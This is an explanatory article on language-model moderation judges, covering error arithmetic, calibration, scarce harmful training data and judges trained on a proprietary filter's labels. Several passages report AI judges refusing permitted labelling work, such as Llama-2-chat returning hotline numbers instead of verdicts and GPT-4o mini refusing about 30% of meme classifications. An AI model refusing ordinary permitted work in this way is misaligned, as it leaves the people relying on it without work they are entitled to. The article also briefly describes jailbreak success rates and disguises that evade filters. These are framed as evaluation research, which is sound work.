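# Language-model judges for content moderation: can they be trusted without harmful training examples?

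## What is a moderation judge, and why are harmful examples scarce?

Content moderation means deciding which messages, images and videos a service will carry and which it will block or restrict. On a social network, the messages come from users. On a chatbot service, about half come from a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to continue any text it receives. The company running the chatbot has reason to check both the users' messages and the model's, and companies often use a second language model to do this. This second model, called a moderation judge, decides whether a text breaks a safety policy, the written rules that define which content is a violation.

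Developers normally use harmful examples, meaning texts that break the policy, to build a judge. They train the judge on some, adjust it with others and test it on the rest. But harmful examples are hard to get, for reasons ranging from rarity to criminal law, and some developers try to manage with few or none. Whether to trust the resulting judge depends a good deal on which of these steps lacked examples.

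### From message to verdict

The first well-known judge of this kind was Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. In *Llama Guard* (2023), Inan, Upasani and colleagues describe an input with four parts: an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's replies, the policy as a numbered list of categories, the conversation, and the format for the answer. The output is "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the code of each violated category. Whether the judge assesses the messages or the replies can change the verdict. In Meta's illustration, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning.

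Many uses require a probability as well as a one-word verdict. Before a language model writes anything, it computes a raw score for every word it could write next. A developer can take the raw scores for "unsafe" (u) and "safe" (s) and calculate the probability of a harmful verdict as exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)). *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this formula to judges of this type. The developer then chooses a threshold and flags every text whose probability exceeds it.

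Llama Guard is a guard model, a general language model fine-tuned (trained further) on texts labelled safe or harmful. Meta's developers needed surprisingly few examples. They took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset, generated replies with an internal model, and asked Meta's red team, specialists in provoking bad behaviour from AI systems, to label the 13,997 resulting pairs. Of the user messages, 3,915 fell under criminal planning and only 89 under suicide and self-harm. During training, the developers sometimes deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply the policy it was given rather than a fixed idea of harm. Later guard models include WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard.

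Smaller classifiers do not take the policy text as input. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) presents one for Polish with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with Llama Guard's seven billion. It gives each text five scores, one per category, and has to be retrained to add a new category. OpenAI's moderation service produces similar output. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), it returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category along with a yes-or-no flag, but OpenAI does not disclose the threshold that links the scores to the flag.

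A strong general model can also act as a judge without special training. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Thinking this way in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The model read each conversation and graded the last reply for one kind of misbehaviour at a time. This approach was less reliable in 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tried several models as judges in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*. GPT-4 did about as well as a small model fine-tuned for the job, but a chat version of Llama 2 refused nearly every moderation task, apparently because it was too cautious about the material.

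### Counting the errors

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 1% are harmful. Its judge flags 90% of the harmful messages (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones (its false positive rate).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Safe | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |

The judge catches 9,000 harmful messages and misses 1,000. It also flags 49,500 safe ones, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only 9,000 out of 58,500, or about 15%.

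The judge in the example is a decent one, but safe messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so the small share of safe messages it flags outnumbers the harmful messages it catches. In general, if b is the base rate (the share of all texts that are harmful), R the recall and F the false positive rate, precision equals bR / (bR + (1 − b)F). About half of Llama Guard's labelled data was harmful, and on a test with that mixture the same judge would reach a precision of 95%. With one harmful message in a thousand, its precision would fall below 2%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to medical testing, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

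Real judges perform similarly. The guard model PolyGuard-8B misses 9.58% of the unsafe user prompts in *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety judges, and wrongly flags 9.11% of the safe ones. If those rates held for the million messages above, about 9% of its flags would be right. Wróbel and colleagues measured precision directly on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users. Their figures work out to 323 flags from Llama Guard 3 8B, of which 44 were right, and 85 from their own small classifier, of which 66 were right. The comparison was not quite even, because they were testing their own product in its own language and marked each judge against its own policy. The 66 confirmed cases are 2.2% of the prompts, which suggests that the 1% in the worked example is realistic.

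Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless here because a judge that never flagged anything would score 99%. Researchers often report AUROC instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing judges but a poor guide to what a moderation team will face in practice. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows a detector's precision varying more than tenfold with the base rate, while its AUROC would stay the same.

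Calibration covers setting a detector's threshold after training, or adjusting its scores so that its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the verdicts that a judge gives with 90% confidence, nine in ten should be correct. To measure how far guard models fall short of this, Liu and colleagues grouped verdicts by confidence and found the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts. They then averaged the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. All nine guard models in their study did poorly. The best on user prompts, WildGuard, had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points, and most of its verdicts came with more than 90% confidence. Two years later, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) still finds that WildGuard and the newer Qwen3Guard classify well but give less reliable confidence estimates.

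Overconfidence is a practical problem because a threshold is only useful if scores lie on both sides of it. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. About 99.8% of the model's scores were at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall when held to a false positive rate of 1%.

### Why harmful examples are scarce

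Most people seldom ask chatbots for anything harmful. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) sampled the prompts that users sent to OpenAI's models and found self-harm in 0.04% and hateful threats in 0.017%. At those rates, 10,000 random prompts would include about four with self-harm and one or two with hateful threats.

Harmful replies can be rarer still, since developers train their models not to write them. Williams and colleagues used automated graders, which flagged 110.2 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 for disallowed sexual content, 39.0 for hate and 3.7 for breaking the rules on self-harm. At the self-harm rate, collecting 1,000 examples would mean going through about 27 million replies. Giving models malicious prompts still yields few harmful replies. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety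 via Partial Generation* (2026), seven models answered a set of prompts, 53% of which were labelled malicious, and only 1,535 of the 41,944 resulting prompt-reply pairs were harmful.

The obvious remedy is to search the traffic instead of sampling it at random. Markov and colleagues used their current moderation model to select likely or doubtful cases for human labelling, and captured up to 22 times as many undesired texts as random sampling did. A moderation system used this way, as a labelling filter, tends to find the kinds of harm it can already partly detect.

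Some harmful examples are illegal to keep. Possession of child sexual abuse material, for instance, is a crime in most countries, so an ordinary developer cannot assemble a training set of it. Developers still need a judge for this category, because OpenAI's graders placed 12.3 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies under sexual content involving minors.

Other texts are dangerous to store. Accurate instructions for making a nerve agent would be good training material for a judge, but they would also be a target for theft. Anthropic trained its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on synthetic examples, which a model writes for training, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

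People also have to read the material. In a survey of content moderators, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, 28.7% saw distressing content every day, and 34.4% had been exposed to child sexual abuse material at work. Those who saw distressing content daily had more psychological distress and more secondary trauma (symptoms that can come from witnessing the suffering of others) than those who saw it less often, although the survey found no such difference in general wellbeing. This association does not prove that the exposure caused the symptoms, but *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that moderators themselves blame the work for anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

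Moderators' exposure to harmful content has been a labour issue for some time. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, reported on moderators for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT who were demanding that the companies reckon with the human toll of the work. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) describes moderators who looked at the worst of social media for years without being told the purpose, which according to the article was to train AI. Sparing some people this work is one of the better reasons to want a judge that needs fewer harmful examples.

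Willing labellers may also lack the knowledge to recognise harm. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in the value credited to a risky asset, and hiding one can mislead investors. Choi and colleagues argue that existing guard models lack the specialised knowledge to catch such requests in finance, medicine and law. They had domain experts label a test set of 2,275 items.

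Finally, researchers can't always get the harmful examples that others have collected. The public release of AEGIS 2.0, a safety dataset of 26,000 interactions, omits the text of some sensitive prompts, and *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes rebuilding them from a separate collection of posts about suicide. Real conversations are harder to obtain because companies with large chat services often keep their logs private. Zheng and colleagues complained about this when they released a million conversations of their own. OpenAI's filter flagged about 5% of those conversations.

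### Four places where the examples can be missing

A judge "without harmful examples" could have lacked them in pretraining, fine-tuning, calibration or testing, and whether it deserves trust depends on which of these stages lacked them.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. If that text includes much of the open web, it contains threats, racist abuse and accounts of crimes unless someone has removed them. Exposure to such text does not necessarily enable a model to judge it. When Inan and colleagues asked the original Llama 2 model, before any fine-tuning, for verdicts on a public test set, it produced only malformed answers.

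When people say a judge was trained without harmful examples, they usually mean that its fine-tuning included no labelled violations. The developer has to use something else instead, such as a written policy, safe text or synthetic examples. A general model that is only prompted to judge has not been fine-tuned for that task, but its developer may still have used many harmful examples to teach it what to refuse.

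A surprising amount of calibration can be done with only safe text. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of one classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT use. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a method for screening emails, uses the same idea to guarantee a limit on the chance of flagging a legitimate message. The developer scores a set of messages known to be legitimate and flags a new one only if few of them score at least as high. With 999 such messages and a limit of 1%, at most nine may do so. The guarantee holds only if new legitimate messages resemble the old ones. They may not, because the messages that someone has confirmed as legitimate are not a random sample.

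Safe text alone cannot show the recall at that threshold, which could be 95% or 20%. When Wróbel and colleagues corrected a threshold in their Polish classifier, its precision on real prompts rose from 67% to 78%, but its recall on a separate set of toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, fell from 70% to 56%. Without the toxic prompts, they would have missed the drop in recall.

The lack of harmful examples matters most in testing. Wróbel and colleagues could label only those of their 3,000 real prompts that at least one judge had flagged. They couldn't identify harmful prompts that every judge missed, so they could not report recall. Having a handful of examples is not much better. Meta set aside a random quarter of its data to evaluate Llama Guard, which leaves about 22 of the 89 self-harm prompts, so a single extra miss lowers the measured recall by more than four points. A judge fine-tuned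 without harmful examples can still earn trust by doing well on a large and varied set of them afterwards. If the test has none either, the judge may be excellent, but its developer cannot know how much it misses.

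## What happens when a proprietary filter supplies the training labels?

Developers who have plenty of text but few labels often send each text to a company's moderation filter, record its verdict, and use the verdicts to train or test their own judge. OpenAI's moderation service is a popular choice because it is free. Using a filter's verdicts saves money and spares people from reading the worst material, but the new judge may also learn the filter's mistakes, and a test labeled by the same filter won't reveal them.

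### How OpenAI built its filter

Markov and colleagues began with almost no examples of self-harm or extremely graphic violence because public datasets contained few, so they had GPT-3 write some. A template specified the subject, the narrator, when the event happened, the type of text and the writing level, along with a word to include, such as "camera", and a phrase to avoid, such as "self-harm". They varied these details at random, labelled the resulting texts and used them to train both the first version of the filter and the people who would label real data.

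From then on, the developers used the filter to find its own training examples. In each round, they took random texts from OpenAI's traffic, masked personal information and scored the texts with the latest version. They sent the labellers likely violations, doubtful cases (scores near 0.5) and a random sample. To measure the benefit, they ran three rounds in which they selected about 2,000 texts out of 500,000. About 40% of the selected texts broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of texts picked at random. The share involving self-harm was 1.85%, compared with 0.09% in the random texts.

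Real examples made a large difference. Markov and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. On real traffic, a model trained on about 90,000 public texts scored 0.063 for self-harm. Adding 69,000 synthetic texts raised this to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic raised it to 0.621. The synthetic texts were mainly meant to correct a bias in the hate category, so this isn't a fair test of synthetic self-harm examples. They helped more in the hate category, raising the score from 0.417 to 0.551.

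Early versions of the filter gave the words "black women" a high score for hate. To correct this bias, the developers wrote template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish", which were hateful when the subject was a group of people and safe when it was an object such as a "black blanket". They traced a similar error to the phrase "all immigrants", which appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful.

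Their quality checks could miss some violations, which matters to anyone who reuses the labels. For each category, they audited the human labellers on ten texts labelled as violations and ten that the model scored above 50%. The second group was meant to catch violations that the labellers had overlooked, but because it included only texts with high model scores, the audit would miss any violation that both the labellers and the model had classified as safe.

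The filter also reflects one company's policy and mainly one language. Only about 5% of its training texts were not in English, and its developers had not rigorously tested it on other languages. It beat Perspective API, a toxicity filter from Google's Jigsaw unit, on public data labelled under OpenAI's policy, but Perspective was better at finding toxic comments in Jigsaw's own comment data. Perspective defines toxicity as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. That definition suits a newspaper's comment section better than a chatbot that someone asks about explosives. A judge trained on either filter's labels learns that filter's policy, even if the judge's developer later writes a different one.

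### Tagging, deleting and certifying

Other developers use these filters in three ways. The mildest is tagging, which means keeping every text and attaching the filter's output. Zheng and colleagues did this with LMSYS-Chat-1M, their collection of a million conversations. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google tagged part of the training data for its PaLM 2 model with Perspective scores. Tagging does little damage, because anyone who distrusts the tags can relabel the texts.

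Deleting flagged texts is harder to undo. Arnett and colleagues cite Gopher, a language model whose developers filtered its training data with Google SafeSearch. SafeSearch mainly removes pornography, so it would have left most racist abuse in place. The standard public release of WildChat, a 2024 collection of ChatGPT conversations, also leaves out conversations that automatic filters flagged as toxic, so researchers who treat it as a sample of ordinary use are working with filtered text.

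The third use is certifying, in which a text counts as safe because the filter did not flag it. In *MM-EVAL*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tested whether judges in various languages prefer a safe reply to an unsafe one. They told GPT-4o-mini to refuse harmful requests, passed its replies through OpenAI's filter, and used the results as the safe half of 914 pairs in ten languages. The unsafe half came from another source, WildGuard's test set, so the filter only had to check replies that were already refusals. The benchmark would probably be much the same without it.

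Zheng and colleagues relied more heavily on certification by OpenAI's filter. They collected 50 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), gave them to six models, and counted a jailbreak as successful if the filter flagged the reply. The jailbreaks succeeded 16% of the time against Llama-2-13B-chat, 34% against GPT-4 and 74% against Alpaca-13B. Harmful replies that the filter missed counted as failed jailbreaks, so the true rates may well be higher. The ranking is more believable than the percentages if the filter misses a similar share of each model's harmful replies.

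For ToxicChat, a 2023 dataset of user prompts from the same chat site, researchers also used existing filters to set aside prompts that were very likely harmless, so that people could concentrate on the rest. In 2024, WildGuard instead used a general-purpose model, GPT-4, to label most of its training data and kept human labels for the test set.

### A judge trained on the filter's verdicts

The moderation experiment in LMSYS-Chat-1M shows what a judge can learn from a proprietary filter's labels. Zheng and colleagues labeled a conversation unsafe if OpenAI's filter flagged any message in it, which gave them 54,427 unsafe conversations out of a million. The filter put 33,968 of these under sexual content, 21,167 under harassment, 9,499 under violence, 3,591 under hate and 863 under self-harm, with some in several categories. The researchers also read a sample of conversations and found many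 harmful messages that the filter had missed. One user, for instance, had hidden a racist request in what looked like a line of code.

The researchers trained their own judge from Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. For each of the five categories, they took the 1,000 messages at the top of the filter's list, then added 1,000 randomly chosen normal messages. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each message, and Vicuna learned to give a similar explanation with its verdict. They also added 3,000 ordinary conversations for variety.

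The quota of 1,000 messages was more selective in some categories than in others. For sexual content, it took the clearest cases from tens of thousands. For self-harm, all 1,000 messages had to come from 863 conversations, so the selection probably went much further down the list, into cases where the filter's confidence was lower.

Zheng and colleagues picked 110 test messages and labelled them by hand. Of these, 85 were toxic messages that version 005 of OpenAI's filter had failed to flag, and 25 were not toxic. The score was micro-F1, which pools the results for all categories. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct labels a judge assigns, FP is the number of wrong ones, and FN is the number it misses. They ran each language model both without a worked example in the prompt and with one.

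| Judge | No example | One example | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 0.64 | +0.19 |
| OpenAI filter, version 006 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Vicuna-7B, before fine-tuning | 0.35 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| Claude 2 | 0.32 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.00 | 0.01 | +0.01 |

The test messages were ones that an earlier version of OpenAI's filter had missed, so the table can't show that a small home-made judge is nearly twice as good as OpenAI's filter. Suppose two filters each catch 80% of harmful messages and make their mistakes independently. If a test consists of the first filter's misses, the first will catch none of them and the second will still catch 80%. Version 006 was the successor to the filter whose misses made up the test and probably shared some of its weaknesses, so its score of 0.36 is weak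 evidence of how well it handles ordinary traffic.

Comparing Vicuna before and after fine-tuning is fairer. Fine-tuning raised its score from 0.35 to 0.65 on messages that the filter had missed, so the new judge did more than memorise the filter's verdicts. GPT-4's explanations may have given it information that the filter lacked. It also trained mostly on the filter's more confident verdicts, which are more likely to be right. Part of the gain may be familiarity with the task, since a single example in the prompt raised Vicuna's score to 0.50 without fine-tuning. The experiment can't separate these causes, and with only 110 messages, the gap between the trained judge and GPT-4 amounts to a few verdicts.

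### The arithmetic of inherited errors

Suppose a filter labels 100,000 texts, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its recall is 60%, so it labels 600 of the harmful texts correctly and the other 400 as safe. To keep things simple, it never flags a safe text. A developer then trains a new judge, often called a student, on these labels.

If the student copies the filter perfectly, it will score 100% on any test the filter labelled, but its true recall will be 60%. The developer can't detect this gap from their own data.

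A better student would look worse on this test. Suppose a student flags the same 600 texts, plus 200 of the 400 that the filter missed, and no harmless ones. Its true recall is 80%, but the filter's labels count those 200 correct flags as errors, so its measured precision falls to 600 out of 800, or 75%. A developer who chose between the two students on this score would reject the better one.

How much of the filter's error a student inherits depends on which texts the filter misses. If the misses are random, the student can largely recover. If a text is harmful with probability p, and the filter has recall R and false positive rate F, the filter flags the text with probability F + (R − F)p. This rises with p as long as the filter is better than guessing, so a student that learns this probability will still rank texts in the right order. In the example, the filter flagged six in ten plainly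 harmful texts, so the student would give such texts a score of about 0.6, and a threshold of 0.5 would catch them all.

Real filters tend to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly. Markov and colleagues reported that theirs was weak on typos and on deliberate disguises, such as spaces between the letters of a slur. If all 400 misses are disguised texts, the student is trained on 400 examples of disguised abuse labeled safe and none labeled harmful. Adding more data labeled by the same filter will reinforce the mistake.

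A student model can also inherit a filter's false alarms. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, ran 3,121 Wikipedia pages through OpenAI's filter, which flagged 2.4% of them. Violence accounted for 81.5% of the flagged content. One flagged page described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, and another covered human rights abuses in Turkmenistan. OpenAI's published policy allows neutral descriptions of violence, so these flags look like errors. A student trained on such labels could learn to treat history and news as violent content.

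Open labellers have this problem too. Arnett and colleagues had Llama 3.1 label two million passages from old books and newspapers, then trained a small classifier on part of them. They noticed that every model they tried was most sensitive to violence, and they chose and prompted the labeller using a human baseline of only 15 passages. But other researchers can at least rerun Llama 3.1 and look for the errors.

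People can check for missed texts by reading a random sample of those the filter passed. In the example, 400 of the 99,400 passed texts are harmful, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about four. Finding four would show that the filter misses harmful texts, but it would give only a rough estimate of recall. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed in the whole set runs from about 110 to about 1,020, which puts recall between 37% and 85%. A precise estimate would require people to read many thousands of texts, which the filter was supposed to make unnecessary.

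### Judges that refuse to judge

A general model used as a labeller may refuse to give a label. Llama-2-7B-chat scored zero in the LMSYS experiment because of such refusals. When shown a message about ways to end one's life, it gave crisis hotline numbers instead of naming the category. Claude 2 also declined some tasks. A year later, Arnett and colleagues tried three models as labellers and found that Claude 3 Haiku was the most likely to refuse, while Llama 3.1 refused less often.

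Later models have also refused to label content, though at widely varying rates. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) asked the model to classify memes as hateful or not, and it refused 144 of 487, about 30%. One of the refused memes was a harmless joke about India since independence. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether other models had complied with harmful requests in English and Somali, and Claude declined 34 of 800 cases, about 4%. These tasks are too different to establish a trend, but a 4% refusal rate is a much smaller problem than Llama 2's near-total refusal.

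The company that hosts a model sometimes blocks text before the model can assess it. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as judges of posts from the social network Bluesky. The study used GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure service, whose filter blocked 521 inputs, about one in six of the 3,306 posts in the study. Azure blocked similar or larger numbers for GPT-4o and Grok 4. Google's service blocked one post sent to Gemini.

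When Azure's filter blocked a post, Chou and colleagues counted the refusal as a "yes", reasoning that the filter screens for much the same content as they were trying to detect. The reported accuracy of GPT-5 is therefore partly the accuracy of Azure's filter.

Dahir's results suggest that counting a judge's refusals as findings of harm can go badly wrong. Dahir, a native speaker of Somali, hand-labelled the 34 cases the judge had declined. The tested model had itself refused the harmful request in 14 of them, given an answer too garbled or irrelevant to classify in 17, and complied in only three. That rule would therefore have been wrong in 31 of the 34 cases. The judge was presumably reacting to the request, which was always harmful, instead of assessing the reply. Leaving out refused items, as Selvanayagam and Kurti did when they calculated their model's accuracy, is not safe either,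 because those items are unlikely to be a random sample of the data.

Providers' filters still block requests to recent models on material unrelated to moderation. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles hidden in stories, the provider's filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra did not have this problem. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes two Chinese providers that rejected large batches of encyclopedia text without indicating which passage was responsible. For one of them, Moonshot, finding the passages that triggered the filter took 105 requests. Moonshot's filter was also inconsistent, letting the same prompt through twice and then blocking it ten times in a row.

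Researchers can avoid a host's filter by running an open model on their own hardware. In Chou and colleagues' study, three open models small enough for a single consumer graphics card recognised between 81% and 97% of violations, compared with 72% to 98% for the proprietary ones. The open models sometimes reached the length limit before giving a verdict, and the researchers excluded the posts where this happened, on 62 occasions. That seems an acceptable drawback for labelling harmful text, since nobody else can block the model.

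### Changing versions, closures and terms

A dataset is easier to trust if its labels all come from the same filter. Dai and colleagues monitored OpenAI's filter weekly in the summer of 2025 and found that its verdicts stayed constant between public updates. General models were less stable. The researchers asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat Wikipedia pages and counted the refusals. For pages on Israel's global image, GPT-4.1's refusal rate rose from 20% to 60% within two weeks in August, with no announcement from OpenAI. GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20% in early September.

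A team that labels data with a hosted general model faces a similar risk, although refusing to repeat a page is not the same as judging it harmful. Labels from August and September may reflect two different policies under one model name. Labels can also vary by chance. When Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the page on anti-abortion movements 100 times, it refused 75 times. A researcher who asked only once would not have known that the case was borderline.

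Dated versions let developers record which filter produced their labels. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes one fixed in September 2024. But the company decides how long a version remains available. OpenAI ended access to its older text-only moderation models in October 2025, so nobody can use them to reproduce labels from 2023. Google is closing Perspective altogether. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a lesson about measurement infrastructure. Researchers who have measured toxicity with Perspective for years will no longer be able to score new texts on the same scale.

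Even while a filter is running, outsiders can't fully inspect it. OpenAI has published the method behind its original filter and a small labelled dataset, but Markov and colleagues withheld the test set drawn from real traffic for privacy and legal reasons. Someone who finds a strange label can't look up the training examples behind it and has to guess at the cause by testing more texts.

OpenAI and Anthropic also contractually restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Before collecting many labels, a developer should ask lawyers whether a moderation judge competes with a company that offers its own moderation service for free. In its moderation guide, OpenAI also forbids developers from submitting known child sexual abuse material, and from sending suspected material to its general moderation model. Developers therefore can't rely on borrowed labels for the category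 in which real examples are hardest to get.

### Where borrowed labels are worth having

Still, there are strong practical reasons to use a filter. Labeling the million LMSYS conversations by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take more than 8,000 hours, and much of the flagged text would be unpleasant to read. OpenAI's service labels them for free, within rate limits.

The labels are also decent on average. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports a consistency of 0.81 between OpenAI's filter and two human annotators, and calls this satisfactory. That may be enough to compare models that behave very differently. But if the figure is simple agreement, the filter and the annotators disagree on about one label in five, which is a lot for data used to train a judge that is supposed to improve on the filter.

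Filters are safest when used to find examples for people to label. OpenAI used its own filter this way and included a random sample, so that some texts reached the labellers regardless of their score. When such a filter misses a harmful text, the new judge has one fewer example to learn from, whereas if the filter also supplied the labels, that text would enter the training data marked as safe.

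## How much does a model know about harm before any safety training?

Pretraining on ordinary web text teaches a model a good deal about harm. To learn to continue threats and insults, a model has to learn some of what distinguishes them from other text. If that knowledge were enough for moderation, a developer would need neither harmful training examples nor labels from an existing filter.

To test what models know about harm before safety training, researchers have removed toxic text from pretraining data, added more of it, and looked for signs of this knowledge inside finished models. Their results suggest that models have the knowledge, but that small models seldom use it to judge content reliably without training on labelled examples.

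### Deleting toxic text

The classic experiment comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), in which Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two public text collections. C4 is a snapshot of the web from 2019, and the Pile combines 22 sources, including books, web pages, code and court filings. For the toxicity experiments, the researchers scored documents with Perspective and deleted those above a threshold, from 0.95 (a light filter) to 0.3 (a heavy one). They also tried deleting the least toxic documents instead, and deleting every document that contained a word from a list of obscenities.

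They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of hateful or offensive text and measured its AUROC on four test sets. To measure toxic generation, they had the models continue a range of prompts without any fine-tuning and counted the continuations that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more. The table gives the average change compared with a model pretrained on the unfiltered collection.

| Filter | Text kept | Identifying toxic text | Generating toxic text |
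|---|---|---|---|
| C4, threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| C4, threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| C4, threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| C4, word list | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |
| C4, least toxic text deleted | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| The Pile, threshold 0.3 | 60.1% | −2.7% | −31.1% |

Filtering reduced the ability to generate toxic text far more than the ability to detect it. The heaviest filter on C4 halved toxic output and lowered AUROC by about a twentieth. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, a collection of hateful texts designed to be hard for classifiers. On its fourth and last round, AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.756, while on ToxiGen, another test set, it fell only from 0.911 to 0.902.

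A shortage of text doesn't explain the loss. Longpre and colleagues also tried a filter that kept documents resembling Wikipedia and books. It deleted more than half of C4, yet identification improved by 1.8%.

The smaller differences in the table are less reliable because pretraining was too expensive for Longpre and colleagues to repeat their runs. They report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, which differ by 1.9 points on one test (0.912 and 0.931). They recommend deleting the least toxic text when the goal is to identify toxicity, but a gain of 1.4% is weak support for that advice. The fall of nearly nine points on DynaHate is harder to attribute to variation between runs.

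Every model in the identification tests had received labelled examples of toxic text, so the experiment can't show how well the models would have judged toxicity without them. The labelled examples did not fully make up for the deleted web text, although they came close on the easier tests.

### Cleaning needs a classifier too

Removing harmful text from pretraining data moves the need for harmful examples to an earlier stage, because the classifier that filters billions of web pages has to learn from labelled examples of harmful text. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes such a classifier, HarmFormer. Its developers ran an automatic labeller over three million web pages and selected 258,000 of them, leaving out many safe pages so that the harmful categories would be better represented.

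Such a classifier's mistakes affect the later model's training data. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compares filtering strategies and finds that those aimed at harm remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), annotators weighed the harm of keeping sentences against the harm of deleting them. One wanted to keep a description of scraping a wart to examine it, because people with the condition could use the information. An annotator also objected to deleting a partisan sentence about asylum seekers because this would remove a political point of view. A judge built on the later model will have been trained on fewer legitimate uses of medical and political language, which could make it more likely to flag them as harmful.

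*Safety Pretraining* (2025) trains a classifier on 10,000 examples annotated by experts, then rewrites harmful texts to explain why they are harmful. The new versions keep the facts and some information about what harm looks like. For a future judge, this seems better than deletion, provided that enough of the original wording remains for the model to recognise real harmful text.

### Adding 4chan

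In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the pretraining data instead of removing it. They pretrained a series of small models, each with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% of the total in steps of five points, and trained two models at each level to reduce the influence of chance.

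Their reason for expecting a benefit is geometric. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and often represents a concept as a direction in the space of those numbers. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is perpendicular to every other and 1 if it coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way. For N concepts in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

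The researchers first tried this on a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, for which the formula gives a minimum entanglement of 0.43. In the trained model, entanglement was around 0.8 for ordinary concepts and higher for concepts that were rare in the training data. Adding examples of the rare concepts brought their entanglement down towards the average. A model trained on few examples of abuse might likewise confuse abuse with something else.

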